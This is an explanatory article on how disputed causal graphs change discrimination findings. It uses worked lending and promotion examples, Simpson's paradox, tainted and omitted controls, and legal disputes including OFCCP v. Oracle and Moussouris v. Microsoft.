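# How discrimination findings depend on disputed causal graphs

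## What is a causal graph, and how does it define discrimination?

A causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), is a diagram of variables with arrows that run from cause to effect and never form a loop. Statisticians and computer scientists use these graphs to study discrimination because a gap between two groups can have several causes, and most people object to, and most laws prohibit, only some of them. Suppose a bank approves 68 percent of loan applicants from one group and 52 percent from another. The 16-point difference might arise because loan officers consider applicants' group membership, because incomes differ, or because one group mostly lives where the bank is cautious with everybody. The approval rates are consistent with all three explanations. Anyone who draws a graph has to commit to one of them precisely enough that someone else can dispute it.

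The lender is the running example. The protected attribute $A$ is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination; $A=1$ is the group with the higher approval rate and $A=0$ is the other group. $D$ is the lender's decision, with $D=1$ for approval. $Y$ is the later outcome that the lender cites as its reason, here repayment. $V$ is a variable whose role people dispute, and $U$ is an unmeasured variable.

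### Arrows, missing arrows and the variables in between

An arrow from income to $D$ means that the decision may depend on income. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) explains that an arrow leaves open how strong the influence is, and even whether it is zero. A missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out a direct influence. An auditor who omits the arrow from $A$ to $D$ therefore assumes that the lender did not directly consider the group.

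A mediator is a variable through which the attribute affects the decision. Income is a mediator if group membership affects what people earn and the lender looks at earnings. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither causes the other. Suppose family origin determines both an applicant's group and the region she lives in, and the lender's branches in one region are strict with everyone. Group and approval will then be correlated even if no branch manager knows any applicant's group. Comparing applicants within a region removes the part of the approval gap that comes from this correlation.

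A collider is a common effect of two variables, and controlling for it can create an association between them where none existed. Suppose the lender approves exactly half of each group, but an auditor works only from the customer file. The file includes every approved applicant, plus half of the refused applicants from group 0, because an outreach campaign signed them up for savings accounts. In the file, the approval rate is 100 percent for group 1 and 67 percent for group 0, so the auditor reports discrimination that does not exist. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) describe the same problem in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, using hiring data from labour-union records, where people appear either because of their politics or because someone hired them.

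A proxy is a variable that stands in for the protected attribute $A$. The term does not name a position in the graph. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) points out that a proxy is just a variable downstream of $A$ that people have chosen to label that way. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of a car insurer. Members of one race more often drive red cars. Aggressive drivers also like red cars and have more accidents, but race has no bearing on aggression or accidents. An insurer that prices by colour therefore overcharges members of that race without using race in its calculation. In a linear model, adding race fixes this, because the insurer can then subtract the part of colour that reflects race and keep the part that reflects aggression.

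### Causes of the decision and causes of the outcome

It helps to know whether people arguing about a lender's graph disagree about what causes $D$ or what causes $Y$.

When a lender's decisions are automated, anyone with access to the code can check part of the first dispute. Kilbertus and colleagues model a decision rule as a node whose parents are its inputs, and the code shows what those inputs are. It doesn't show whether group membership affects income, address, or whatever $V$ represents. The causes of repayment are even harder to establish, because no code specifies them. A lender that defends its use of income by saying that income predicts repayment is making a claim about employers, illness, family wealth and many other things outside the lender.

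A perfectly accurate decision can still pass on someone else's prejudice. Kusner and colleagues imagine a prejudiced employer who turns away qualified members of one group, some of whom then default because they have no job. In this example, the attribute causes default through its effect on employment. A lender who refused exactly the people who would default would make no mistakes about $Y$, but its decisions $D$ would still reflect the employer's prejudice.

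### Interventions and effects

Analysts use the do-operator to separate the causal and non-causal parts of a gap. $P(D=1\mid A=1)$ is the approval rate among people in group 1. $P(D=1\mid do(A=1))$ is what the approval rate would be if everyone's group were set to 1 and everything downstream adjusted. On the graph, intervening on $A$ deletes every arrow that points into $A$, so confounders no longer affect it.

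How much this can matter shows in an invented school system from Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*. An algorithm fires teachers, and some suspect it of punishing those whose classes started the year with weak students. The raw firing rates are equal, 5.8 percent for teachers of weak classes and 5.8 percent for teachers of strong ones. But neighbourhood is a confounder $Z$, affecting both class level and firing. The remedy is to take the firing rate within each kind of neighbourhood and weight it by that neighbourhood's share of the whole population:

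$$P(D=1\mid do(A=a))=\sum_z P(D=1\mid A=a,Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

This gives 13 percent for weak classes and about 4.4 percent for strong ones, so the effect is almost nine points even though the raw gap was zero.

Nobody can assign a person's race or sex, and some find the idea of intervening on them suspect. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that the effect of such an intervention has a definite meaning inside a model even if no one could run the experiment. Kilbertus and colleagues are less comfortable with the idea and prefer to intervene on proxies such as a name, which an experimenter can change.

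Back to the lender, with income as the only mediator $M$ and, for now, no confounders. The figures are invented.

| | Share with high income | Approval, high income | Approval, low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| Group 0 | 40% | 70% | 40% |

Write $p_a(m)$ for the approval rate in group $a$ at income level $m$, and $q_a(m)$ for the share of group $a$ at that level. The raw disparity is the difference in decision rates before any adjustment:

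$$P(D=1\mid A=1)-P(D=1\mid A=0)=0.68-0.52=0.16$$

The total effect is the whole causal effect of the attribute on the decision. Without confounders it equals the raw disparity:

$$TE=P(D=1\mid do(A=1))-P(D=1\mid do(A=0))=\sum_m p_1(m)q_1(m)-\sum_m p_0(m)q_0(m)=0.16$$

For the direct effect, the part that does not pass through the mediator, keep group 0's incomes as they are and switch only the way the lender treats the group:

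$$DE=\sum_m\,[\,p_1(m)-p_0(m)\,]\,q_0(m)=0.4\times0.10+0.6\times0=0.04$$

For the indirect effect, keep group 1's treatment and switch only the incomes:

$$IE=\sum_m p_1(m)\,[\,q_1(m)-q_0(m)\,]=0.8\times0.3-0.4\times0.3=0.12$$

So 4 of the 16 points are direct and 12 come through income. These calculations follow from the general definitions in Plečko and Bareinboim, who give the indirect effect the opposite sign and therefore subtract it. Makhlouf and colleagues use another convention, which changes the incomes while keeping group 0's treatment. That gives 9 points instead of 12, and the parts no longer add up to 16, because in this example a high income helps group 1 more than it helps group 0. Two honest auditors can therefore report different indirect effects from the same table, so they need to state which definition they used.

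If there is a measured confounder $Z$, the analyst computes the same sums within each value of $Z$ and averages them over the population. The raw disparity then has a third part, usually called spurious, in addition to the direct and indirect parts. This analysis assumes that no unmeasured variable $U$ affects two or more of $A$, $M$ and $D$.

Averages can also conceal discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim construct a start-up that favours men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. If there are as many younger applicants as older ones, the average direct effect of sex is zero, even though the firm considers sex in every case.

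They also show that different causes can produce the same raw disparity, using a stylised university that admits men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women. In one model, the university ignores sex, but men are 20 points more likely to choose a science department, and science applicants are 70 points more likely to get in ($0.2\times0.7=0.14$). In the other, it ignores the department and gives men a 14-point advantage. Admission rates by department would distinguish these two models. But Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even the complete joint distribution of the recorded variables is not enough, in general, to determine whether a predictor discriminates along a path nobody has justified.

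### Counterfactual fairness

The effects above are averages over a population. Counterfactual fairness is a demand about each person: the decision should have the same distribution in the actual world and in one where that person had belonged to the other group. In the formula of Kusner and colleagues, with $X$ for everything else on the applicant's file and $U$ for her unmeasured background,

$$P(D_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=d\mid X=x,A=a)=P(D_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=d\mid X=x,A=a)$$

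for every decision $d$ and every alternative group $a'$. To check it, one infers from the file what the applicant's background factors probably were, changes her group, and then recomputes everything downstream, income included, before looking at the decision again.

A lender can always meet this strict standard by using only variables that the attribute does not affect. But if group affects income, a lender that uses income will generally fail, and so will the lender that predicts every default correctly. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence but mention variants that exempt particular paths.

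### The Standard Fairness Model

A real loan file may have fifty variables, and no one can defend the presence or absence of an arrow for each of the 1,225 pairs. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a coarser graph, the Standard Fairness Model, which sorts the variables into four groups: the attribute, the decision, a set of confounders $Z$ that the attribute does not affect, and a set of mediators that it may affect. The attribute and the confounders may share a hidden cause. Arrows within a group do not matter, so one such graph represents many detailed ones. For COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending in Broward County, Florida, they put age and sex among the confounders of race, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge among the mediators. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) adopts the same template because it takes less modelling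 work and still lets the analyst compute the effects.

That leaves sorting the variables into the boxes and assuming that no hidden common causes link the boxes in other ways. Addresses are hard to sort. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as a confounder, while Binkyte and colleagues treat home address as an illegitimate mediator. In a policing example by Kusner and colleagues, race affects where people live because of historically segregated housing. Region was a confounder in the earlier lender example only by assumption.

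### Which paths are allowed

Suppose everyone accepts the lender's graph and its figures, with 4 points of the disparity direct and 12 through income. They still can't make a finding of discrimination without deciding whether income is an allowed variable, meaning one on which the decision may legitimately depend even though it differs between groups. The unjustified disparity is 4 points if income is allowed and 16 if it is not. A finding therefore requires both a factual graph and a judgement about its paths, and data on incomes can't supply that judgement. *Causal Humility* (2026) argues that when an auditor claims to explain a disparity and not only to describe it, the claim is only as good as the causal model behind it.

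The judgement can differ between mediators. *PopResume* (2026), a test of AI résumé screeners, divides the mediators into job-relevant qualifications and demographic proxies and computes an indirect effect for each set. Since qualifications and proxies can affect each other, the size of each effect depends on which set one switches first, and the test averages over both orders.

Because nobody labels every variable, the default treatment of unlabelled ones also matters. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish a skeptic, who objects to every path from the attribute to the decision unless an allowed variable lies on it, from a benevolent observer, who objects only to paths through a proxy. A lender might use income (labelled allowed), postcode (labelled proxy) and years at the current address (unlabelled). The skeptic and the benevolent observer agree about income and postcode. But if group membership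 affects how often people move house, only the skeptic objects to the use of years at the current address.

### A loose fit with the law

US law has two main discrimination doctrines. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact is using a neutral practice that burdens a group without adequate justification. Plečko and Bareinboim place them on a spectrum that runs from the ban on disparate treatment, which requires the attribute to have no direct effect, to the most extreme form of disparate-impact doctrine, which would require it to have no effect at all. Business necessity, the defence that a practice serves a legitimate business need, sets the point in between by allowing effects through some mediators. *FairPFN* (2025) gives the example of a research company that hires people with doctorates. On this reading, the lender's 4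 points are a disparate-treatment problem, and the other 12 are a disparate-impact problem unless using income counts as a business necessity.

Makhlouf and colleagues instead classify both direct and indirect effects as disparate treatment. Researchers also disagree about confounding. Binkyte and colleagues hold that a gap due to a confounder should not count as discrimination, whereas Plečko and Bareinboim interpret disparate impact as also covering spurious gaps.

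Intent is a bigger difficulty because no arrow in the graph represents it. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for most consumer-credit rules, revised its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) still bans one kind of neutral criterion, a proxy that a lender designs or applies with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a group. Two lenders could therefore share the same graph, in which group affects postcode and postcode affects approval, but only one would be breaking the law if only that lender used postcode with such an intention.

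The same rule ended disparate-impact liability under that Act, effective 21 July 2026 according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The Supreme Court has recognised such liability in employment, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and in housing, under the Fair Housing Act, but has never decided whether it exists under the credit statute. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Under the CFPB's reading, the 12 points that run through income would violate the credit statute only if the lender had chosen income in order to keep group 0 out. This would be so whether or not anyone thinks income should be an allowed variable.

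## How can one changed arrow reverse a finding?

Suppose another lender has the record below, again with invented figures. The groups are now men ($A=1$) and women ($A=0$), and the disputed variable $V$ is the applicant's income band.

| | Share in high band | Approval, high band | Approval, low band | Approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Women | 40% | 84% | 34% | 54% |

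The last column follows from the others: $0.7\times0.80+0.3\times0.30=0.65$ for men and $0.4\times0.84+0.6\times0.34=0.54$ for women. Women's approval rate is 11 points lower than men's overall but 4 points higher within each income band.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because a high income adds 50 points to the approval rate of either sex, and men are 30 points more likely to have one:

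$$0.65-0.54=0.5\times(0.7-0.4)-0.04=0.15-0.04=0.11$$

If the shares had differed by only 8 points, the overall gap would have been zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) cites simulations in which the association reverses in at most about 3 percent of random tables. It warns that this figure may mean little in practice, because researchers can divide real data along many dimensions.

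### The same table under rival graphs

Start with income as a mediator, so that sex affects income, income affects approval, and sex may also affect approval directly. The definitions used for the previous lender give

$$DE=0.4\times(0.80-0.84)+0.6\times(0.30-0.34)=-0.04$$

$$IE=0.80\times(0.7-0.4)+0.30\times(0.3-0.6)=0.15$$

and a total effect of 0.11. The minus sign means that the direct effect favours women. Both conventions for the indirect effect agree this time, because a high income helps men and women equally.

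As with the previous lender, the finding depends on whether income is an allowed variable. If it is, the auditor excludes the 15 points and reports that the lender favours women by 4 points. If it is not, she includes them and reports 11 points against women.

Intermediate answers are also possible. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives a wage example in which a group's occupations reflect both its members' preferences and discrimination. The raw wage gap measures discrimination only if the effect of preferences is zero. Suppose, by analogy, that employers' discrimination explains 20 points of men's 30-point lead in high incomes, and preferences explain the other 10. If only the discriminatory part counts, two-thirds of the 15 indirect points, or 10, count, and the finding is $10-4=6$ points against women. An auditor could not determine that split from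 the lender's files.

The arrow between sex and income could also run from income to sex, even though nobody's salary determines her sex. A lender records the sex of whoever signs the form, and $V$ might be household income. If well-off couples usually apply in the husband's name and poorer couples in the wife's, then income affects the recorded sex of the applicant, and $V$ is a confounder.

Researchers have this kind of dispute about race and socioeconomic position. According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race because of earlier social and historical processes, whereas position in adulthood may be a mediator. The epidemiologists Kaufman and Cooper, quoted in the article, hold that a person's race precedes all measured social status, which would make every measure of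 social status a mediator.

If $V$ is a confounder, the auditor has to average the approval rates over the whole population's incomes. With equal numbers of men and women, 55 percent of applicants are in the high band, so

$$P(D=1\mid do(A=1))=0.55\times0.80+0.45\times0.30=0.575$$

$$P(D=1\mid do(A=0))=0.55\times0.84+0.45\times0.34=0.615$$

The total effect is now 4 points in women's favour. The indirect effect is zero because no path runs from sex through income to approval, and the 15 points are now spurious. For someone who counts only the effects of sex as discrimination, it no longer matters whether income is an allowed variable.

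Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, derive the general formulas for these two graphs. Their direct effect weights the gap in each income band by the band's share of the whole population, while the definition above uses its share of all women. Both weightings give the same result here because the gap is 4 points in both bands. They also found that reversing one arrow changed the sign of an indirect effect in the COMPAS data. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026), a heart-failure study, the direct and indirect effects both changed sign between two graphs, but the error bars were too wide to support either sign.

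### Why the numbers do not choose the graph

Among 100 men and 100 women in the loan table, the high band has 70 men and 40 women, and the low band has 30 men and 60 women. A programmer could simulate these applicants by drawing each person's sex first and then their income, with a 70 percent chance of the high band for men and 40 percent for women. She could also draw income first and then sex, with a 64 percent chance of being a man in the high band and 33 percent in the low band. If she then applies the same four approval rates, both programs produce the same table, however many applicants she simulates.

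Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, describes how the statisticians Lindley and Novick made this point in 1981 by using the same numbers in two examples. In the medical example, the third variable was the patient's gender, and a doctor should trust the results within each gender. In the farming example, plant colour replaced the treatment and plant height replaced gender. Height depends on colour, so a farmer should trust the combined results.

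Pearl's back-door criterion explains the difference. To estimate a total effect, an analyst controls for variables that block every non-causal path starting with an arrow into $A$, but not for anything downstream of $A$. When income is a confounder, such a path runs from approval back through income to sex, and controlling for income blocks it. When income is a mediator, there is no such path, and controlling for income removes part of the effect.

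Pearl shows that each additional control can reverse the answer again. In his illustration, students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't, lower grades when compared with students of the same age, and higher grades again when also matched on parents' income. Controlling only for variables that came before the decision can also mislead. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) gives an example of a variable that precedes the treatment but still introduces bias when controlled for, because it is a collider between two unmeasured causes.

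Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, advises medical researchers to adjust for confounders and generally not for mediators or colliders. Discrimination audits often depart from this advice on purpose. In a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, researchers found that men got in more often overall but found no bias towards men in any individual department. Gender plausibly affects which department a person applies to, so department is a mediator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends comparing applicants within departments because the question was whether departments treated women differently, which concerns the direct effect of gender. The same reasoning supports comparing applicants within income bands, but that comparison works only if no hidden variable affects both income and approval.

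### When the control is tainted

A tainted variable is a control that may itself be a product of the discrimination under investigation. Suppose a company gives its employees scores for promotion. Let $U$ be skill, which the auditor can't measure and which has the same distribution among men and women. Let $W$ be 1 for women and 0 for men. Managers give each employee a rating $V$, and a committee then gives a promotion score $D$. Both subtract a point from women:

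$$V=U-W,\qquad D=U-W$$

A man with skill 7 gets a score of 7, and an equally skilled woman gets 6. The auditor, who sees only ratings and scores, compares people with a rating of 6. The men have skill 6 and the women have skill 7, but all have a score of 6. The auditor reports a gap of zero, even though every woman has lost a point.

If the committee is instead fair, so that $D=U$, and the managers rate people as before, men with a rating of 6 get a score of 6 and women with the same rating get 7. Controlling for the rating now makes women look favoured by one point, so a committee that corrected for its managers' prejudice would appear to discriminate against men.

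More generally, if the managers subtract $t$ points from women and the committee subtracts $d$, then

$$V=U-tW,\quad D=U-dW\quad\Rightarrow\quad D=V+(t-d)W$$

The true gap is $-d$, but the auditor finds $t-d$. Controlling for the rating therefore shifts the estimate in women's favour by $t$, the amount the managers took off women's ratings. With $d=1$ and $t=0.4$, the auditor detects discrimination but reports 0.6 points instead of 1.

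On the graph, the rating is a collider, with arrows from both sex and skill, and skill also affects the score. Cinelli and colleagues list this structure among their bad controls. The same structure also casts doubt on the 4 points in the loan table. If women need to be more reliable than men to reach the high income band, the women in each band will on average be more reliable than the men. A lender that rewards reliability would then approve a larger share of the women in each band, even if it didn't favour women.

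Now suppose instead that the committee never meets anyone and copies the managers' ratings, so that $D=V$. The figures are the same as in the original case, where $D=U-W$, but the arrows are different. The committee now treats a man and a woman with the same rating identically, so zero is the correct measure of whether it considers sex, even though women still lose a point through the rating. To interpret the zero, the auditor has to find out what the committee saw.

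In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) use this distinction to defend many discrimination studies. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to press charges. Racial bias may have affected the arrest and the report, but both existed before the prosecutor formed any impression of the person's race. A researcher can therefore estimate the effect of that impression by comparing similar reports, provided that a condition called subset ignorability holds. Among arrested people with the same recorded facts, race must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if she thought the person was white, or if she thought the person was Black. The condition would fail if prosecutors also read witness statements that the researcher lacked and those statements were more common in white people's cases.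 In the promotion example, skill has the same role as the missing statements whenever the committee can observe it.

Biased selection into the data causes a similar problem. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) point out in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that police records omit civilians whom officers saw but did not investigate. Suppose officers encounter 200 Black and 200 white civilians, half of each group in serious incidents and half in minor ones. They stop everyone in the serious incidents but only Black civilians in the minor ones. They use force in 50 percent of serious stops and 10 percent of minor stops, but each rate is 5 percentage points higher if the civilian is Black.

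So they use force in 50 of 100 stops of white civilians and in 70 of 200 stops of Black civilians. In the stop records, force is 15 points less common against Black civilians, but among everyone the officers encounter, it is 10 points more common against them. An analyst who knows how serious each incident was can recover the 5 points of extra force within stops, which is the quantity Gaebler and colleagues want. She can't use these records to recover the full harm of stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. *Bias both ways*, a commentary on the dispute, adds that under other assumptions the usual analysis can overestimate one kind of discrimination and underestimate another by even more.

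Controlling for work history can conceal a disparity that earlier discrimination produced. In an experiment reported in *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022), hiring managers rated résumés for entry-level jobs. An earlier study had found that employers turned away Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones, so some of the résumés with Black names had the work history that such treatment would produce. These scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than résumés with white names and the work history typical of white applicants, even though the managers knew about the earlier discrimination and how it had shaped the histories. When the histories came from the same distribution, the names made only a small and statistically insignificant difference, so an auditor who controlled for work history would have found almost nothing.

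### When a relevant cause is missing

Dropping every suspicious control creates the opposite problem. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes loan officers who consider payment history, which the auditor's data do not include. If payment history differs by race, the auditor may find discrimination where there is none.

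For a numerical case, suppose a lender approves 90 percent of applicants with a clean payment history and 40 percent of the rest, whatever their sex. If 80 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women have a clean history, the lender approves 80 percent of men and 70 percent of women. An auditor without the histories sees an unexplained gap of 10 points. The omitted-variable bias is the effect of a clean history on approval times the difference between the groups:

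$$(0.90-0.40)\times(0.80-0.60)=0.10$$

Omitting a cause can also hide discrimination. Suppose 60 percent of the men and 80 percent of the women have clean histories, and the lender lowers every woman's chance of approval by 10 percentage points. It then approves $0.6\times0.90+0.4\times0.40=70$ percent of men and $0.8\times0.80+0.2\times0.30=70$ percent of women, so the auditor sees no gap. The arithmetic is the same whether sex affects payment history or a hidden common cause affects both payment history and who applies.

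So the auditor needs to control for payment history, unless earlier discrimination affected it. For example, earlier lenders might have charged women higher interest and so caused some of the missed payments. Jung and colleagues note the same difficulty with postcodes, which one analyst may exclude as a proxy for race and another may include as relevant to the decision. If controlling for a variable hides an unjustified disparity, the error is called included-variable bias. An auditor can't tell whether including or omitting the variable is the error from how much the gap changes when she adds it.

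### Missing arrows and wrong outcomes

Leaving out a real arrow can distort a finding more than adding a false one. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports a test in which deleting the direct arrow from the protected attribute to the outcome cut a measure of discrimination from 0.430 to 0.012, while adding a false arrow to the correct graph raised it only to 0.445. This makes sense because an analyst can estimate the strength of a false arrow and find it close to zero, but she doesn't estimate an arrow she has ruled out. The test covered only one false arrow in one graph, though, and others can mislead. If a hidden common cause links sex and income, for example, a false arrow from sex to income will make a spurious gap look like an effect of sex.

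In the loan table, an auditor who leaves out the arrow from sex to approval will attribute the whole 11 points to income and miss the 4 points in women's favour. An auditor who leaves out the arrow from sex to income may see no reason to control for income, and so report 11 points of direct discrimination against women. The second auditor could catch her mistake, because sex and income are correlated in the table. When an algorithm has drawn the graph, *Causal Humility* warns against treating a missing arrow as evidence that no such social mechanism exists, because the graph depends on which variables were recorded and which procedure was used.

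An auditor can also get every arrow right and still compare people on the wrong outcome. Bohren and colleagues argue that anyone measuring discrimination has to say what makes two people "equally qualified". Another of their experiments illustrates why. They assigned workers to groups at random and gave recommenders a performance signal that was too high for one group and too low for the other. Recommenders who didn't know about the groups could not treat two people with the same signal differently because of group membership, so an auditor who used the signal to measure performance would have found no discrimination. But there was a large disparity between the groups when workers were compared by the number of tasks they had completed.

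The table below sets out which way each error can push a finding.

| Error | What goes wrong | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed arrow | The auditor takes a mediator for a confounder, or the reverse | Taking a mediator for a confounder drops the indirect effect, which can hide discrimination or reverse its sign. The opposite mistake counts a spurious gap as an effect of the attribute. |
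| Missing arrow | The auditor rules out an effect without estimating it | Without the arrow from $A$ to $D$, direct discrimination disappears. Without the arrow from $A$ to $V$, an indirect effect can look direct. |
| Hidden common cause | An unmeasured variable affects both $A$ and $D$, or both $V$ and $D$ | If it helps the disadvantaged group less, discrimination looks larger than it is. If it helps that group more, discrimination looks smaller or vanishes. |
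| Controlled collider | The auditor compares people with the same rating, or only people whom an earlier decision put in the file | If the disadvantaged group faced a higher bar, discrimination looks smaller or reverses. If the file contains too many of that group's refusals, discrimination looks larger. |
| Wrong outcome measure | The auditor matches people on a distorted record of $Y$ | If the record understates the disadvantaged group's performance, harsher treatment looks justified. If it overstates that performance, fair treatment looks discriminatory. |

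## What do regulators and firms disagree about?

A regulator and a firm can analyze the same records and report different gaps between groups. For example, a lender might consider how long applicants have held their current jobs. The regulator leaves tenure out of its analysis and finds that women's approval rate is 8 percentage points lower than men's. The lender controls for tenure and finds a gap of 2 points. Four disagreements could explain the difference, and evidence can settle some of them better than others.

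The regulator and the lender may disagree about whether tenure affects approval or repayment. They can settle the question about approval by reading the lender's code, but the code doesn't show whether tenure affects repayment, which the lender sees only for people it approved. To find out, the lender could approve some short-tenure applicants at random and wait to see how many default.

Regulators and firms may disagree about whether sex shaped tenure. If employers push women out of their jobs after they have children, tenure is a mediator, and the lender's 2 points leave out part of the effect of sex. Most of the evidence about this is in the employers' files, and researchers who use those files have to defend a causal graph of their own. A variable that the firm itself produces, such as job grade, is easier to investigate because the firm knows who assigned the grades and when.

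Regulators and firms may disagree about whether the analysis leaves out an important factor. If a lender says its loan officers also looked at savings, the regulator can demand the savings records, add them to the analysis and see whether the gap between groups shrinks. That settles the claim about savings, but it can't show that nothing else is missing.

Finally, regulators and firms may agree on every arrow in the graph and still disagree about whether a path is legitimate. Both sides might accept that childbirth shortens women's job tenure and that people with short tenure default more often. They could use data to check whether another variable would predict default equally well with a smaller gap between women and men. But legislators and courts have to decide whether a lender may put women at a disadvantage because of that pattern.

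People in real disputes seldom separate these questions. An employer who complains that a regulator "compared people in different jobs" may mean that the job affects pay, that sex did not affect who got which job, or that paying by job is legitimate. In what was then the US Department of Labor's largest enforcement case against a federal contractor, the parties argued mostly about the first two claims.

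### OFCCP v. Oracle

The Department of Labor's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) enforced Executive Order 11246, a 1965 order that forbade federal contractors to discriminate. It began auditing the headquarters of the software company Oracle in 2014 and sued in January 2017. By the trial in December 2019, it alleged that Oracle had underpaid women, Asian and Black employees at its headquarters by $401 million over four years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Oracle allegedly underpaid women and minorities by $400 million* (2019). The claim about women covered product development, information technology and support, while the claims about Asian and Black employees covered only product development. The agency said more than 5,000 women and 11,000 Asian employees had lost pay, according to *Oracle accused of underpaying women, minorities by $400M* (2019).

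In January 2019 the agency estimated the underpayment at up to 25 percent for similar work, but at the time of the trial its estimate was up to 20 percent for some women, or $37,000 in 2016. Its expert, the labour economist Janice Madden of the University of Pennsylvania, then testified that damages could reach $800 million (Albarazi, 2019, *Oracle's Pay Unequal By Up To $800M, Economist Testifies*).

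OFCCP proposed two indirect routes from sex or race to pay. It alleged that Oracle steered women and minority employees into lower-paid jobs, and that it set salaries partly by what people had earned elsewhere, which carried over any discrimination by earlier employers. Before the trial, the judge had ruled that the agency would have to show intentional conduct, though not bad faith, for its disparate-treatment claims.

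#### Which controls each side wanted

OFCCP changed its position on career level during the case. According to the law firm Seyfarth's summary of the original complaint, the agency ran a regression within each job function and found statistically significant gaps after controlling for job title, career level, job specialty, full-time status, exempt status (roughly, whether overtime rules apply), time at the company and estimated prior work experience. HR Dive reported that OFCCP later amended the complaint to allege that Oracle assigned women to lower career levels than men.

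That amendment made career level a possible tainted variable. The original regression understated the gap if Oracle placed women at too low a level, but if it did not, a regression without career level would overstate the gap by comparing junior women with senior men.

At trial, Madden analysed large groups of employees within each job function. Oracle's economist testified that the disparities came from differences between the jobs people performed (Albarazi, 2019, *Economist Testifies Oracle Pay Disparities Not Discriminatory*). Wilkinson and Cohen, in *Six Ways OFCCP Can Reboot After Pay Discrimination Losses*, write that the agency wanted to pool employees who did different work and adjust for the differences statistically, but contractors had long maintained that it could not mix dissimilar groups.

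Suppose two developers at Oracle have the same title and level, but Oracle pays one more because it has trouble finding engineers for the product that developer works on. If men work on such products more often than women, comparing pay by title and level will show a gap in men's favour, while comparing pay within each product may show none. The right comparison depends on whether managers kept women off the better-paid products or the developers arrived with different skills.

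#### Why the judge rejected the agency's models

On 22 September 2020, Richard Clark, the administrative law judge, issued a decision of about 280 pages recommending that the case be dismissed. ASE, an employers' association, and JD Supra's *OFCCP Loses Oracle Case At Trial* both quote his main findings. Their commentary strongly favors Oracle, but the quotations show which parts of the agency's causal account he rejected.

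Clark found that Madden's analysis did not compare people who did similar work. The jobs required particular skills and experience, often with particular products, and pay also depended on an employee's organisation within the company. Her measures of education and experience were rough and missed much of what Oracle paid for. Madden answered that she did not need to control for such differences when comparing groups. In the formula for omitted-variable bias, this amounts to assuming that the groups do not differ on the missing variables. Clark replied that this "assumes away the important question about potential explanations for the raw disparities".

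He found that Madden's model did not attempt to study steering and left out the major factor that determined which job a person held. This weakened the argument for leaving job assignment out of the pay regression. An auditor who calls a control variable tainted needs some evidence of how people came to differ on it. The pay gap can't provide that evidence, because it would look the same whether women had applied for lower-paid jobs or Oracle had steered them there.

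Clark also thought that some of the causal arrows OFCCP alleged did not exist. He found that Oracle had no policy or practice of using prior pay to set salaries, so the last step in the alleged path from earlier employers to Oracle salaries was missing. The Department's lawyers had also described a centralised, "top-down" system, while Oracle called the allegations "entirely divorced" from how it set pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle, DOL Dig in Heels Over $400 Million Pay Bias Claims* (2019). Clark rejected the agency's account and found that lower-level managers made most of the pay decisions. Executives influenced pay through budgets, instructions and approvals, but he considered these unlikely means of the alleged discrimination, as HR Dive reported.

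Paretti and Lotito (2020), in *Oracle's Victory in Pay Discrimination Suit May Reshape OFCCP's Enforcement Practices*, quote the judge's conclusion that the statistics did not even show "disparities to be explained" by discrimination or by reliance on prior pay. He also found that Oracle had not intentionally discriminated in pay or job assignment, which goes further than finding the agency's proof inadequate. But his finding on assignment rested partly on the lack of a good model of assignment, so it is weaker evidence about Oracle than a careful study that found no steering would be.

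The two sides disagreed about whether scarce skills explained the pay gap at Oracle and about how employees came to be in their jobs. Neither seems to have disputed that Oracle may pay more for those skills. Better records on applications, products and assignments could have resolved much of the disagreement.

#### The same problem at Microsoft, and a second case against Oracle

A single control can change an estimate considerably. *Moussouris v. Microsoft Corp* (Robart, 2018) describes regressions by the economist Henry Farber in which one set of controls narrowed the gender pay gap to 6.3 percent. Adding job title narrowed it to 2.8 percent, still far too large for chance to explain. Farber cautioned that the lower figure might understate the gap because Microsoft systematically placed women at lower levels than men. He called title, career stage and stock level tainted variables.

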